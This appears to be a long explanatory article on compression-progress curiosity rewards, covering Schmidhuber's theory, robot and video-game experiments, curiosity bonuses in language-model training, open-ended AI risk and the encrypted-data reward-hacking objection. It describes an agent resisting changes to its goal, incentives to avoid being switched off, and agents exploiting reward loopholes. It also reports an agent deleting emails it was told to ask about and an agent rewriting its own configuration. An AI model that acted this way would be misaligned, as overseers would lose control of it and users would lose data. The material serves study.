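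Schmidhuber's example of a joke is a list of the "Four Big F's" that drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The reader expects another F, so the last word takes extra bits to store. The reader then connects it to the familiar F-word for mating, and the whole line becomes easier to compress. He equates the fun with the bits saved, so a random last word would not be funny, even though it would be just as surprising.

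The evidence for all this is thin and consists mainly of two of Schmidhuber's own drawings. One shows a woman's face whose features lie on a simple grid, and the other shows a butterfly and a vase with a flower, drawn entirely with arcs of circles. He reports that some people find the face beautiful and that people who understand the circles tend to like the second drawing better. He also says he found it very rewarding to discover the constructions after hundreds of failed attempts. But he didn't compare the drawings with similar ones that lacked the hidden geometry, and nobody measured how many bits a viewer saved.

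In a better-controlled study in 2005, Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti showed that a measure of surprise explained certain patterns of human visual attention better than some earlier approaches. Schmidhuber identifies this measure with the information gain of his 1995 agent. The result supports a link between learning and where people look, but it doesn't show that people enjoy what they learn from or that compression explains humour.

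Schmidhuber proposed a direct test in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and rate how much they enjoyed it. Their enjoyment should peak when their predictions were improving fastest and vanish once they could predict everything. Everyday experience can't replace this experiment, because he excludes pleasures that come from external rewards, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that recalls a first kiss. If someone still loves a song after a hundred hearings, a defender of the theory can always attribute that to memories.

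### Adding curiosity to another goal

Most designers want an agent to do more than learn, so Schmidhuber combines curiosity reward with external reward, in the simplest case by adding them. Graziano and colleagues imagine a robot that mines ore on a distant planet. It gets external reward for the ore it digs up, and curiosity helps it learn where the ore is and how to mine it. When the two rewards are simply added, though, their relative scale matters a great deal. If a tonne of ore earns 1,000 units of reward and each saved bit earns one, the rover's discovery of the daily temperature curve earns almost as much as 98 tonnes of ore.

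Schmidhuber expects the balance to shift toward external reward over time. In a world where the agent eventually has nothing more to learn, curiosity reward fades, while external reward, such as daily food, keeps coming. This is reassuring for a robot that can't leave its planet. A more capable robot could prevent the fading by going somewhere with more to learn, so its designer would have to weight the two rewards correctly from the start.

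Schmidhuber argues that, because computing power is limited, designers should build curiosity into an agent instead of waiting for it to discover that curiosity is useful. Some theoretical learning methods are optimal in the sense that no other method beats them by more than a constant factor. Mathematicians usually ignore constant factors, but this one could be so large that the agent would not finish in any realistic lifetime. A real machine performs perhaps 10 trillion operations per second, and with built-in curiosity it doesn't have to use them to discover that exploration helps.

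Schmidhuber acknowledges that this argument sets aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat". In his later overview, he grants that one can always design an environment in which curiosity makes the agent do worse, but argues from experience that the real world is benign enough. The cat here is the agent, and harm means a loss of external reward, so harm to other people would count only if the designer had included it in that reward.

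Other researchers modelled curiosity as a need with a set point. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner's PSI theory describes five human needs: existential needs such as food and water, sexuality, belonging to a group, competence and certainty. Güss, Burger and Dörner (2017) explain in *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving* that the need for certainty becomes active when it deviates from a set point, which differs between people. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach based a computer model called MicroPsi on this theory. In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, Bach gives each of the agent's demands a target value, including the demand to reduce uncertainty. Identifying an object or seeing an expectation come true moves this demand towards its target, but it then drifts away again by itself. The agent therefore never finishes exploring for good,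 though it can attend to food or company in between. Familiar surroundings can also satisfy a MicroPsi agent, whereas they would bore an agent rewarded for compression progress.

### Ideal curious agents

Schmidhuber first asks how this reward would guide AIXI, an ideal planner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers all computable environments that could have produced its history and picks the action with the highest expected reward up to some point in the future. It would need infinite computing time, so nobody can build it, but it sets a standard for real agents. Ordinary reinforcement learners are not guaranteed to cope with a reward that runs out as they learn, whereas AIXI would predict this and plan in advance what to learn next.

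In this design the planner is far more capable than the compressor, which has to remain an ordinary program so that the agent can compute its reward. The planner is like a brilliant teacher who is paid according to a slow pupil's progress, and who might do best by making up easy lessons, whether or not they relate to the outside world. An agent could therefore maximise compression progress without discovering anything that would interest a human scientist.

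Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs only finite computing power. It starts with an ordinary learning program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code and its goal, which here is to maximize the expected sum of future curiosity reward. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher, but only once it has proved that rewriting now serves this goal better than continuing to search. The machine therefore never makes a rewrite that it can't prove is better, even if the rewrite would work.

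The proof requirement also protects the machine's curiosity. The machine could remove its curiosity only if it proved that doing so would bring in more curiosity reward than keeping it, which will almost never be true. Omohundro's chess robot refuses to learn checkers for a similar reason, though here the refusal follows from the mathematics of the design. The subjects that interest the machine would keep changing, but people who wanted to give it a different purpose could not rely on it to agree.

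### A small experiment

Ngo, Schmidhuber and Ring (2011), in *Compression Progress-Based Curiosity Drive for Developmental Learning*, tested the reward in a very simple world. At each step the agent saw two random binary digits and chose one of four functions to study, each with its own small neural network as predictor:

- The constant function always gave 1.
- The linear function repeated the first digit.
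- The nonlinear function, known as XOR, gave 1 when the two digits differed and 0 when they were the same.
- The pseudo-random function gave outputs from a random-number generator.

The reward was the number of bits by which a newly trained network shortened the record for its function, after accounting for the size of the network's weights. The agent received reward only when the new network beat the best earlier one, so it couldn't gain reward by forgetting. It usually chose the function that had recently brought the most reward, but sometimes picked one at random.

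In a typical run, the agent learned the constant function within about 100 steps and then spent most of its time on the linear one, occasionally trying XOR without success. After about 1,500 steps, it suddenly began to make progress on XOR and switched to it. It never focused on the pseudo-random function.

The agent thus moved from easy functions to hard ones without being told the order. Its success with XOR depended on occasional random choices, because for more than a thousand steps XOR seemed as unlearnable as noise. An agent that chose only by past rewards might have abandoned XOR before it began to yield any. The experiment also left out most of what makes the general proposal difficult. The four functions were fixed in advance, and the agent never had to plan a series of actions to reach something interesting. Ngo and colleagues also did not compare the agent with one that chose functions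 at random.

### Can past progress predict future progress?

The trouble with XOR is general, because an agent can measure compression progress only after learning but has to decide beforehand what to work on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether the record of past breakthroughs can help with that decision.

They imagine searching for explanations of some data in order of complexity, measured in bits. Most of the time a more complex explanation saves no more than it costs. Occasionally one captures a real regularity, and the total description, meaning the explanation plus whatever it leaves unexplained, gets shorter. Suppose the search has reached explanations of $t$ bits, and the last breakthrough came at $m$ bits. Then the probability of any further breakthrough is roughly

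$$2^{-(t-m)},$$

apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. Each additional bit of complexity without a breakthrough halves the chance, and after ten bits it has fallen by a factor of about a thousand. The reason is a matter of counting. Data that need a more complex explanation have fewer bits left over that can vary freely, so there are far fewer such data.

The result depends on what kind of world the agent expects. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three possibilities by imagining a monkey at a keyboard. If the monkey types the data directly, the formula holds and further progress is very unlikely after a long gap. If the monkey types programs and the data are their output, the chance of further progress falls at the same rate, but the expected progress is much larger, by a factor of about 2,500 when the best description so far is 100 bits longer than the complexity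 the search has reached. If long-running programs are also less likely than fast ones, the agent should expect almost no further progress.

In the proofs, the best subject to study is the one that produced a breakthrough most recently, and the size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. Many practical curiosity methods instead choose subjects by the size of recent progress.

The proofs involve running times far too long for any physical computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. They ran about 120 million programs in a system that rewrites strings of letters, 34 million in a row of cells that follow a fixed rule, and 2.3 billion in Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions. In all three, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last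 breakthrough grew. Penalising long running times made less difference than in the theory, especially for the row of cells.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that natural subjects such as living things and the climate are different, because each discovery there uncovers new puzzles. A long history of progress would then be a good reason to expect more, even after a period without any, but they have not yet found a mathematical description of such a world. The kind of world a powerful curious agent expects could matter as much as its reward formula. An agent that expected a world of random programs would soon abandon any subject that stopped producing breakthroughs, including people, while one that expected many layers of hidden order might keep studying the same subject for a very long time.

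## What agents run on curiosity alone have done

Researchers have tested compression progress only in small experiments, such as the one with four functions, but they have tested simpler curiosity rewards on a larger scale. They tried these rewards on a robot dog in the 2000s and on dozens of video games in 2018, often without giving the agent a task, and have used them to train language models since 2025. The robot and the game-playing agents were far too weak to be dangerous, but some of their habits are relevant to what a stronger agent with the same reward might do.

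### A robot that follows its own progress

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) set out to build a robot that learns one skill after another without anyone choosing the order. A robot rewarded for prediction error would be unsuitable because it might repeatedly run into a wall to see how it bounces off, which they warn can be dangerous.

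Rewarding a fall in error avoids the problem of the wall, but only if the robot compares errors from similar situations. Suppose its average error is 0.6 when it practises its grip and 0.2 when it follows a moving object. Switching from the first activity to the second lowers its error by 0.4 although it has learned nothing, so a robot rewarded for that fall would keep switching between activities. Schmidhuber's 1991 agent could compare its errors in each of its 100 states with earlier errors in the same state, but a robot with continuous sensors never meets exactly the same situation twice.

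Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, therefore sorts situations into kinds as it goes along:

1. The robot stores every experience as a row of numbers: its sensor readings, its action and the readings that followed.
2. All experiences start out in one region. When a region holds too many of them (about 250), the robot cuts it in two at some value of one sensor or action setting. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
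3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from that region's experiences. This also stops the robot from overwriting one skill while it learns another.
4. The robot keeps a list of past errors for each region and computes learning progress as
$$L = \bar{e}(t-15) - \bar{e}(t),$$
where $t$ counts the predictions made in that region and $\bar{e}$ is an average over about 25 recent errors.
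5. Before acting, the robot considers a sample of possible actions, finds the region that each belongs to and picks the one with the highest $L$. About a third of the time it acts at random instead.

As in the three-room example, noise and mastered skills both score about zero, so the robot goes where its error is still falling.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested curiosity alone on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker, which had to predict its distance from a toy. One range of sounds made the toy move at random. A second made it jump to the robot, so the distance was almost always zero. A third made it stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 steps, the robot settled on the sounds that made the toy jump. It later switched to the sounds that kept the toy still, and it mostly avoided the ones that made the toy move at random. Over 100 runs,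 it learned to predict its distance from the stationary toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. The random robot was ahead at the start, because the curious one was still making the toy jump, which was the easier case to predict.

The main test was the Playground Experiment. The researchers put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy that it could bite and another that it could bash. The robot couldn't walk. It could turn its head, bite while crouching to a chosen depth, and bash with a chosen strength and angle. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth or had something swinging in front of it. It did not know how these were connected, for example that a bite succeeds only when it faces the right toy. One run went through these stages:

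1. The robot acted at random and rarely saw or touched a toy.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
4. It bashed without looking at the toy.
5. It looked around one of the toys, learning how it left and re-entered view.
6. It bit the toy that could be bitten, often with success.
7. It bashed the other toy, again often with success.

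Runs on the real robot took many hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions and used them to build a simulation, which they ran 200 times. Every simulated robot had a period of regular successful biting, and 78% had a period of successful bashing. In 34% of the runs, the robot began by just looking around, then went from aimless to well-aimed attempts at both biting and bashing. In some of the other runs, it took up bashing before biting.

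This is good evidence that a reward for progress can produce skills that nobody asked for, roughly in order from easy to hard. But the designers had built in the bite and the bash. They also let the mat come to rest after each action, so the robot could not use anything up or build on what it had done. The robot considered only the progress it expected from its next action, so it could not give up some learning now to learn more later, as gathering resources would require.

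### Video games without the score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran curious agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. For speed and simplicity they went back to the 1990 rule and rewarded prediction error. Predicting every pixel worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Their agents instead turned each image $x$ into a shorter list of features $\phi(x)$ and predicted those. If the agent takes action $a_t$ at time $t$ and $f$ is its prediction, the reward is

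$$r_t = \left\| f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \right\|^2.$$

In one version, a network with random weights produced the features. In the other, a network learned to infer the agent's action from two successive images, so its features should mainly describe things the agent can affect.

The researchers tracked the game score but never gave it to the agents. Agents using the learned features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using the random features did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

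Beating random play is a weak test, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works as well as it does because people design games to lead players to new things. In Breakout, for example, a player scores by knocking bricks out of a wall, and each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so finding something new is nearly the same as playing well. Nobody designed the physical world that way, so a curious agent outside a game would be less likely to end up doing what people want.

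### The television in the maze

The same researchers didn't notice any agent getting stuck on noise in these games, so they built a maze to test for it. The maze had nine rooms, and agents got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

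The agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, so this did not test curiosity alone, and that reward may have drawn some agents away from the screen. The learned features did little to prevent the television from distracting agents. They should leave out things that the agent cannot affect, but here the agent operated the television.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dealt with noise by changing what the agent predicts. A fixed network $g$ with random weights turns the current image into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat{g}$ learns to reproduce them. The reward is

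$$r_t = \left\| \hat{g}(x_t) - g(x_t) \right\|^2.$$

The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so the prediction error doesn't come from chance. It is large mainly for images unlike those the agent has seen before. The reward therefore measures how unfamiliar an image is, not how much the agent learns from it, so a television that keeps showing new pictures might still hold the agent's attention.

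In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on this curiosity reward alone, without the game score, regularly found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. In the best setting, four runs out of five reached a score of 6,700 at some point, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. They did not sustain that score, because picking up the same key repeatedly brings almost no curiosity reward. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards explored more rooms. A reward 500 steps away counted for about 61% of an immediate one in the more far-sighted setting and less than 1% in the other.

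Burda and colleagues then gave agents the game score as well and compared the two kinds of curiosity in six games where rewards are hard to find. The table gives average final scores.

| Game | Score only | Score and error about the next scene | Score and random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
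| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next scene did so badly in Montezuma's Revenge because randomness in the game had the unintended effect of a noisy television. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers had made the game occasionally repeat the previous action. An agent standing on the boundary between two rooms could not predict whether its next step would carry it across, and it ended up going back and forth between them.

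### Death, skulls and a broken emulator

Agents in most game experiments stop earning reward when the game ends, which by itself gives them a reason to stay alive. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed this incentive by having agents that died restart at the opening scene and continue collecting curiosity reward. The agents still learned to avoid dying. According to the researchers, this is because death returns an agent to a part of the game that it has seen many times and can predict well.

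An agent can lose considerable reward by dying. Suppose it earns 1 unit of reward per step in unfamiliar scenes and 0.1 in familiar ones, and needs 300 steps to get back to where it died. It then loses 300 × 0.9 = 270 units. So these agents had a reason to survive, although nobody rewarded survival and death was not final. That reason depends on the opening scene being more familiar than the current one. If both were equally new, the agent would lose nothing by dying, and if the opening scene were newer, it would do better to die. A game built that way would test the explanation. An agent that someone switches off permanently can observe nothing more, and theorists have studied the implications of this for much more capable agents.

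Curiosity can also draw an agent towards danger. When an agent trained with both the game score and random network distillation had collected all the points it reliably could, it often began to interact with things that could kill it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues think this may be because such moments are hard to reach and so are rare in the agent's experience. If they are right, the habit is worrying, because accidents and disasters are also rare, and a reward for unfamiliarity doesn't distinguish harmless rare events from harmful ones.

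In the two-player Pong experiment, a single curious agent controlled both paddles, so it had nothing to gain from winning. Over time it learned to keep the ball in play for longer. Eventually the rallies lasted long enough to reach a limit of the emulator, the program that imitates the old game console. The emulator began to cycle at random through background colours and stopped responding to the paddle controls. The agent's play then broke down, and nothing suggests that it had been trying to cause the fault. But a reward for prediction error favours a screen that flashes random colours, so an agent able to foresee the fault would have had a reason to play for it.

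The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To get through the last two doors, a player has to leave two easier ones shut. The agent with random network distillation rarely saved its keys for them, because the curiosity reward for doing so was too small to outweigh the points from using the keys at once. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method can't handle exploration that requires coordinated decisions over a long time.

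The agent failed to save keys because it planned badly, and a better planner with the same reward might well save them. The games, like the small worlds of the 1990s, also contained no people to harm and no off switch to guard. For both reasons, this result should not be reassuring. Better planning would probably not fix flaws in the reward itself. A cleverer agent with the same reward for prediction error would probably just find the boundary between the two rooms sooner.

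### Curiosity in the training of language models

Researchers have more recently added curiosity to language models. According to *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), a model trained only to give correct answers gradually explores less, and its performance then levels off or falls. The paper proposes a small, capped bonus for uncertainty about what to write next. This bonus improved performance substantially, even when the model had many attempts at each problem.

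*CDE* (2025) instead uses a bonus for surprise. Its measure, perplexity, is high when a model gave low probability to the words that it ended up writing. If $r$ is the reward for the answer and $B$ is the surprise, the bonus is

$$\min\left(\alpha B, \; \frac{|r|}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\kappa$ sets the cap. Take a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and $\kappa = 2$. A surprising right answer can earn up to 1.5 and a predictable one about 1. A surprising wrong answer gets about −0.5, while a confident wrong one gets about −1. The cap is there because a model with an unlimited bonus could earn reward by writing improbable nonsense.

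*Count Counts* (2025) uses similar safeguards for a bonus based on how unfamiliar a line of reasoning is. The method adds up the uncertainty over the whole answer and takes the square root, so 100 equally unfamiliar steps earn 10 units instead of 100. It also ignores isolated spikes and scales the bonus down so it can't outweigh the reward for a correct result.

These methods reward curiosity less than correct answers because their designers expected too much curiosity to spoil the training. That is sensible engineering, but we can learn little from the results about what a language model would do if curiosity were its main reward. The bonuses also measure surprise or unfamiliarity rather than learning, so they are closer to the 1990 rule than to its successors.

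The method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) comes closer to curiosity alone because it trains a language model without an answer key. The model receives a reward when its different lines of reasoning lead consistently to the same answer, and a separate curiosity reward when it takes steps to which it had assigned a low probability. The curiosity reward is needed because a model's answers can become more alike during training, which leaves little to compare. However, the goal is still to solve given problems, and several lines of reasoning can lead to the same wrong answer.

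Learning progress has returned in another role, as a way to choose what a model should practise. The agent in *MAGELLAN* (2025) is a language model that estimates its past and current success rate for each of a large number of goals. It then picks goals in proportion to the size of the change. Here is an example with four goals:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Change | Share of practice |
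|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 60% |
| Mastered | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| Out of reach | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Slipping | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 40% |

The agent doesn't have to try every goal to estimate its progress, because it can generalise from goals it has practised to others with a similar meaning. It counts losses as well as gains, so it returns to skills it is forgetting. Progress only selects the goal, and the model's training still depends on whether it achieves that goal, so this doesn't reopen the 1991 agent's forgetting loophole.

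Progress on a single goal does not show how much that goal helps with others, however. Learning to make a tool, for example, may be slow at first but then open up many other goals. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, therefore combined measured learning progress with a language model's judgement of how much a skill would help with other tasks and whether practising it directly was likely to work yet. They tested this on 256 goals written in plain language in Craftax, a simulated game world. When the aim was to do well on all the goals, some learners improved only a little faster, while others made larger gains that lasted to the end of training, depending on how each learner carried skills over from one task to another.

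Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that a language model's judgement can guide such a process indefinitely. A model trained on human writing can predict what people would find interesting, but an AI may learn most from something else, and the model has no special ability to predict what that AI could learn next. Relying on human taste has a safety advantage they don't discuss, because it keeps the agent's interests fairly close to ours. If they are right, designers who want faster progress will have a reason to give up that advantage.

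### Are open-ended systems harder to control?

A separate group of researchers studies open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing new things without a final goal. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. Novel means that an observer who stopped learning would find later products harder to predict. Learnable means that an observer who has seen more of the system's history predicts better, which rules out a television showing static.

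A curious agent may be one way to build an open-ended system. But when the observer is a person, a system no longer counts as open-ended once its products become too complicated for people to understand, so Hughes and colleagues regard keeping people informed as part of making the system work at all. Schmidhuber's reward depends only on what the agent itself learns, so it would continue even after people could no longer understand what the agent produced.

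They describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design" and say that nobody knows how to steer one towards a goal without making it less open-ended. They argue for these claims but don't support them with experimental findings. They do cite evidence that novelty can run out quickly in a closed world. AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of automatically generated tasks, was already showing signs of a plateau, and they expect that ten times as much computing power would have exhausted its world. This supports the view that a curious agent needs an ever richer environment, but the agents in these experiments could not get one for themselves.

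Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-endedness creates risks that a fixed goal does not. One can at least expect an agent with a fixed reward to do things that earn a lot of it, but there is no similar basis for predicting what an open-ended system will do. A safety test that the system passes now may not cover what it invents later. They also think that safety, speed and novelty cannot all be maximised together.

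The argument from unpredictability is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out the learnability half of the definition. An observer who stops learning will be surprised, but one who keeps watching will predict better. Whether human overseers can keep up is a practical question that the definition alone can't settle. A curious agent's reward rule is also fixed, so some of its behaviour is predictable, although not what it will study next.

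The incidents Sheth and colleagues describe are second-hand and don't involve curiosity. In one, an agent called OpenClaw was working on a user's email and had instructions to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the program shortened its record and lost the instruction, and the agent began to delete messages. In another, OpenClaw set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Both are good reasons to worry about agents that run for a long time and can change their own instructions. In the first case, though, the agent was pursuing an ordinary task, so the incident is at least as much evidence against fixed goals as against open-ended ones.

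In the earlier paper *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman are more candid about the lack of evidence. They distinguish between what a designer hopes for, what the training process rewards and what the agents want. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control and care about justice and art. Most worries about the paperclip maker concern an agent that can never outgrow a bad goal. Ecoffet and his co-authors suggest that it might sometimes be good for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, as people have.

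That is a hopeful reading of a single case, and an agent could just as well outgrow a good incentive. Ecoffet and colleagues' other evidence, from biology, is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues say the existing experiments don't settle whether creativity and control can be reconciled, and they propose new ones. One would copy a search partway through and run the copies separately to see how far they drift apart. Another would have a robot controller discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

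Letting a curious agent spend resources on its own improvement would test the fear about resources more directly. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes an agent that earns reward for learning progress and must spend from a budget to observe, act, remember and compute. It could also spend part of that budget on better senses or a wider range of actions. Csaky predicts that it would do so as long as the extra learning justified the resources used, but accepts that this would be wrong if the agent never invested despite clear gains, or overspent regardless of the resources required. This is still a hypothesis. Csaky also wants to develop such agents in the physical world instead of a computer sandbox, which would remove the confinement that kept the video-game agents harmless.

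## The 2009 proposal and the encrypted-data objection

None of the agents in these experiments was capable enough to look for the best possible way to earn its curiosity reward. In October 2009, at a conference in New York, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that the best way for an agent rewarded for compression progress would be to build a device that encrypts a monotonous stream of bits, watch the output for a while, and then look at the key. He thought the agent would do this instead of doing science or making art.

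### What happened at the summit

Schmidhuber spoke at the Singularity Summit, hosted by the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute announced in a press release that he would discuss "the mathematical essence of beauty and creativity" (Singularity Institute, 2009). In his talk, he presented compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, art, science, music and humour.

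The best-known account of what followed is *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky helped to found. It reports that Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as "the best and most moral utility function for an AI", meaning the formula an AI uses to score how desirable outcomes are. In the question period, Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would build objects that generate secret keys at random, use them to encrypt very regular streams of 1s and 0s, and then reveal the keys. Yudkowsky (2016) retold the story in a Stanford talk, *The AI Alignment Problem*, and mocked the idea that an AI would need only this goal.

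The other sources support only part of this. In the blog post *Singularity Summit 2009*, Khan, who was in the audience, calls Schmidhuber's talk very funny and probably his favourite. He mentions arguments about novelty and patterns, but no moral claim and no exchange with Yudkowsky. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society, headed its live report "Asking too much of 'compression'" and later described the talk as "lively and engaging, if silly". The paper behind the talk makes no moral claim either. In it, Schmidhuber writes that many systems have a real goal beyond satisfying their curiosity, which is to solve problems that others set them.

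Schmidhuber offered compression progress as a general explanation of art and science and as a drive worth building into machines, but only his critics report that he called it the most moral goal for an AI. He may have said something like it on stage. The conference archive, MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, has a recording of the talk but no transcript. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on whether Schmidhuber said it, because it applies to any powerful agent whose main reward is compression progress.

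### Adding up a lifetime of reward

A fixed history can yield only a limited reward, but a living agent keeps receiving data. With $C(p, h)$ again standing for the size of a history $h$ under a compressor $p$, let $a(t+1)$ be the arrival cost of an observation, meaning the extra bits that the current compressor needs to store it:

$$a(t+1) = C(p(t), h(\le t+1)) - C(p(t), h(\le t)).$$

Adding up the rewards from the start of the agent's life to time $T$ then gives

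$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(t+1) = C_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a(t+1) - C(p(T), h(\le T)),$$

where $C_0$ is the size of the compressor that the agent started with. Apart from this small constant, the lifetime reward is the cost of all the data on arrival minus the cost of the whole history at the end. The ideal data therefore look random when they arrive and turn out to be simple later.

Schmidhuber estimates that humans receive about 100,000 bits of sensory input per second, or 360 million bits an hour. The table compares four ways of spending that hour. The landscape entry is based on the assumptions that the agent can already predict nine tenths of what it sees and that a discovery then halves the rest.

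| One hour in front of | Cost on arrival (million bits) | Cost at the end (million bits) | Reward (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| A landscape | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Yudkowsky's device | 360 | almost 0 | almost 360 |

The device picks a random key of, say, 256 bits and uses it to encrypt an endless row of zeros. Without the key, the output looks like white noise. There are about $10^{77}$ possible keys, so a machine that tried ten trillion every second would need around $10^{64}$ seconds to try them all. At the end of the hour, the device displays the key. The agent can now replace the hour of noise with the key and a short instruction to encrypt zeros with it. The device can then start again with a new key, and the agent has to store the encryption program only once. The device has to choose the key because the agent records its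 own actions, so any key the agent chose would already be in its history.

The planetary rover's discovery of the daily temperature curve gave a reward of 97,920 bits, which this device provides in less than a second. A scientific discovery can occasionally yield a large reward at once, because it shortens the entire record. After ten years in front of the landscape, a law that removed 1% of the bits needed to encode the data on arrival would save about 32 billion bits, as much as the device provides in nearly four days. But the landscape data takes only 10,000 bits per second to encode on arrival, so even an agent that eventually explained all of it would receive at most a tenth of the reward the device offers over the same time.

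The device combines Schmidhuber's two boring extremes. Its output looks like white noise until the agent has the key, and is then as simple as the dark room. Penalizing the agent for arriving data would remove the attraction, but its total reward would then be highest when its final compressed history was smallest, so it would do best to stay in the dark room. Without the penalty, the agent has a reason to explore, but also a reason to build the device.

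Because the history keeps growing, an agent can earn reward without limit where there is nothing left to learn. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a world in which every observation is the same. They score the agent's compressor by the length of its model plus the length of the data given the model, and they choose a programming language in which copying the model takes one bit. The best model is always an exact copy of the history, so each new observation makes the old copy out of date, and replacing it saves at least one bit. They constructed this language for the purpose, and in another language the same world yields only a limited reward. But the example shows that counting the size of the model, as Schmidhuber does, does not always stop an agent from earning reward by copying.

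Yudkowsky's device would fail under one reading of the formula. Suppose that in its first session the agent learns the general skill of trying every key it sees on any noise it has stored. In the next session, its old compressor can shrink the noise as soon as the key arrives, so the old and new sizes are equal and the reward is zero. In Schmidhuber's simplest definition, though, the compressor is a program that reproduces one particular history, so every new key requires a new program and brings the full reward. A designer could choose to reward only new general skills, but the agent would then get nothing for applying a known method to new data, as astronomers do when they work out the orbit of another comet. The device could also get around this rule by hiding each key behind a new kind of puzzle.

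### Rayhawk's version and the price of searching

Steve Rayhawk raised a similar objection in 2009, and Looks (2010) published it in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer string that looks random. The agent first observes 2n bits from a generator with an n-bit seed, and then gains access to the seed. It can now store the seed and the generator instead of the sequence, which saves about n bits. Increasing n can make this saving arbitrarily large.

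Looks points out that the seed is valuable only if the agent couldn't have managed without it. An agent might instead store a program that tries every possible seed and keeps the one whose output matches the start of the sequence. Whether this helps depends on what the agent can run and how the reward formula treats running time:

- If the agent can't carry out such a search, it has to store all 2n bits until it sees the seed. The seed then saves about n bits, and the objection holds.
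- If the agent can search and running time is free, it needs to store only the search program and the start of the sequence. Looks concludes that the seed is superfluous and the objection disappears.
- If the formula charges for the logarithm of the running time, as one of Schmidhuber's measures does, the search is no longer free. It takes about $n \times 2^n$ steps, and the logarithm of that is $n + \log n$. Looks compares this with about n bits for storing the seed, and puts the gain at only $\log n$.

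The last calculation seems to leave out the roughly n bits of the original sequence that the search program needs to recognise the right seed among $2^n$ candidates. Looks mentions a stored prefix when running time isn't penalised, but doesn't seem to count it when running time is. The next table shows the revised calculation for a seed of 1,000 bits and a sequence of 2,000, ignoring the fixed length of the programs.

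| Assumption | Cost without the seed (bits) | Cost with the seed (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search possible | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Search possible, running time free | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Running time charged, as Looks counts it | 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 |
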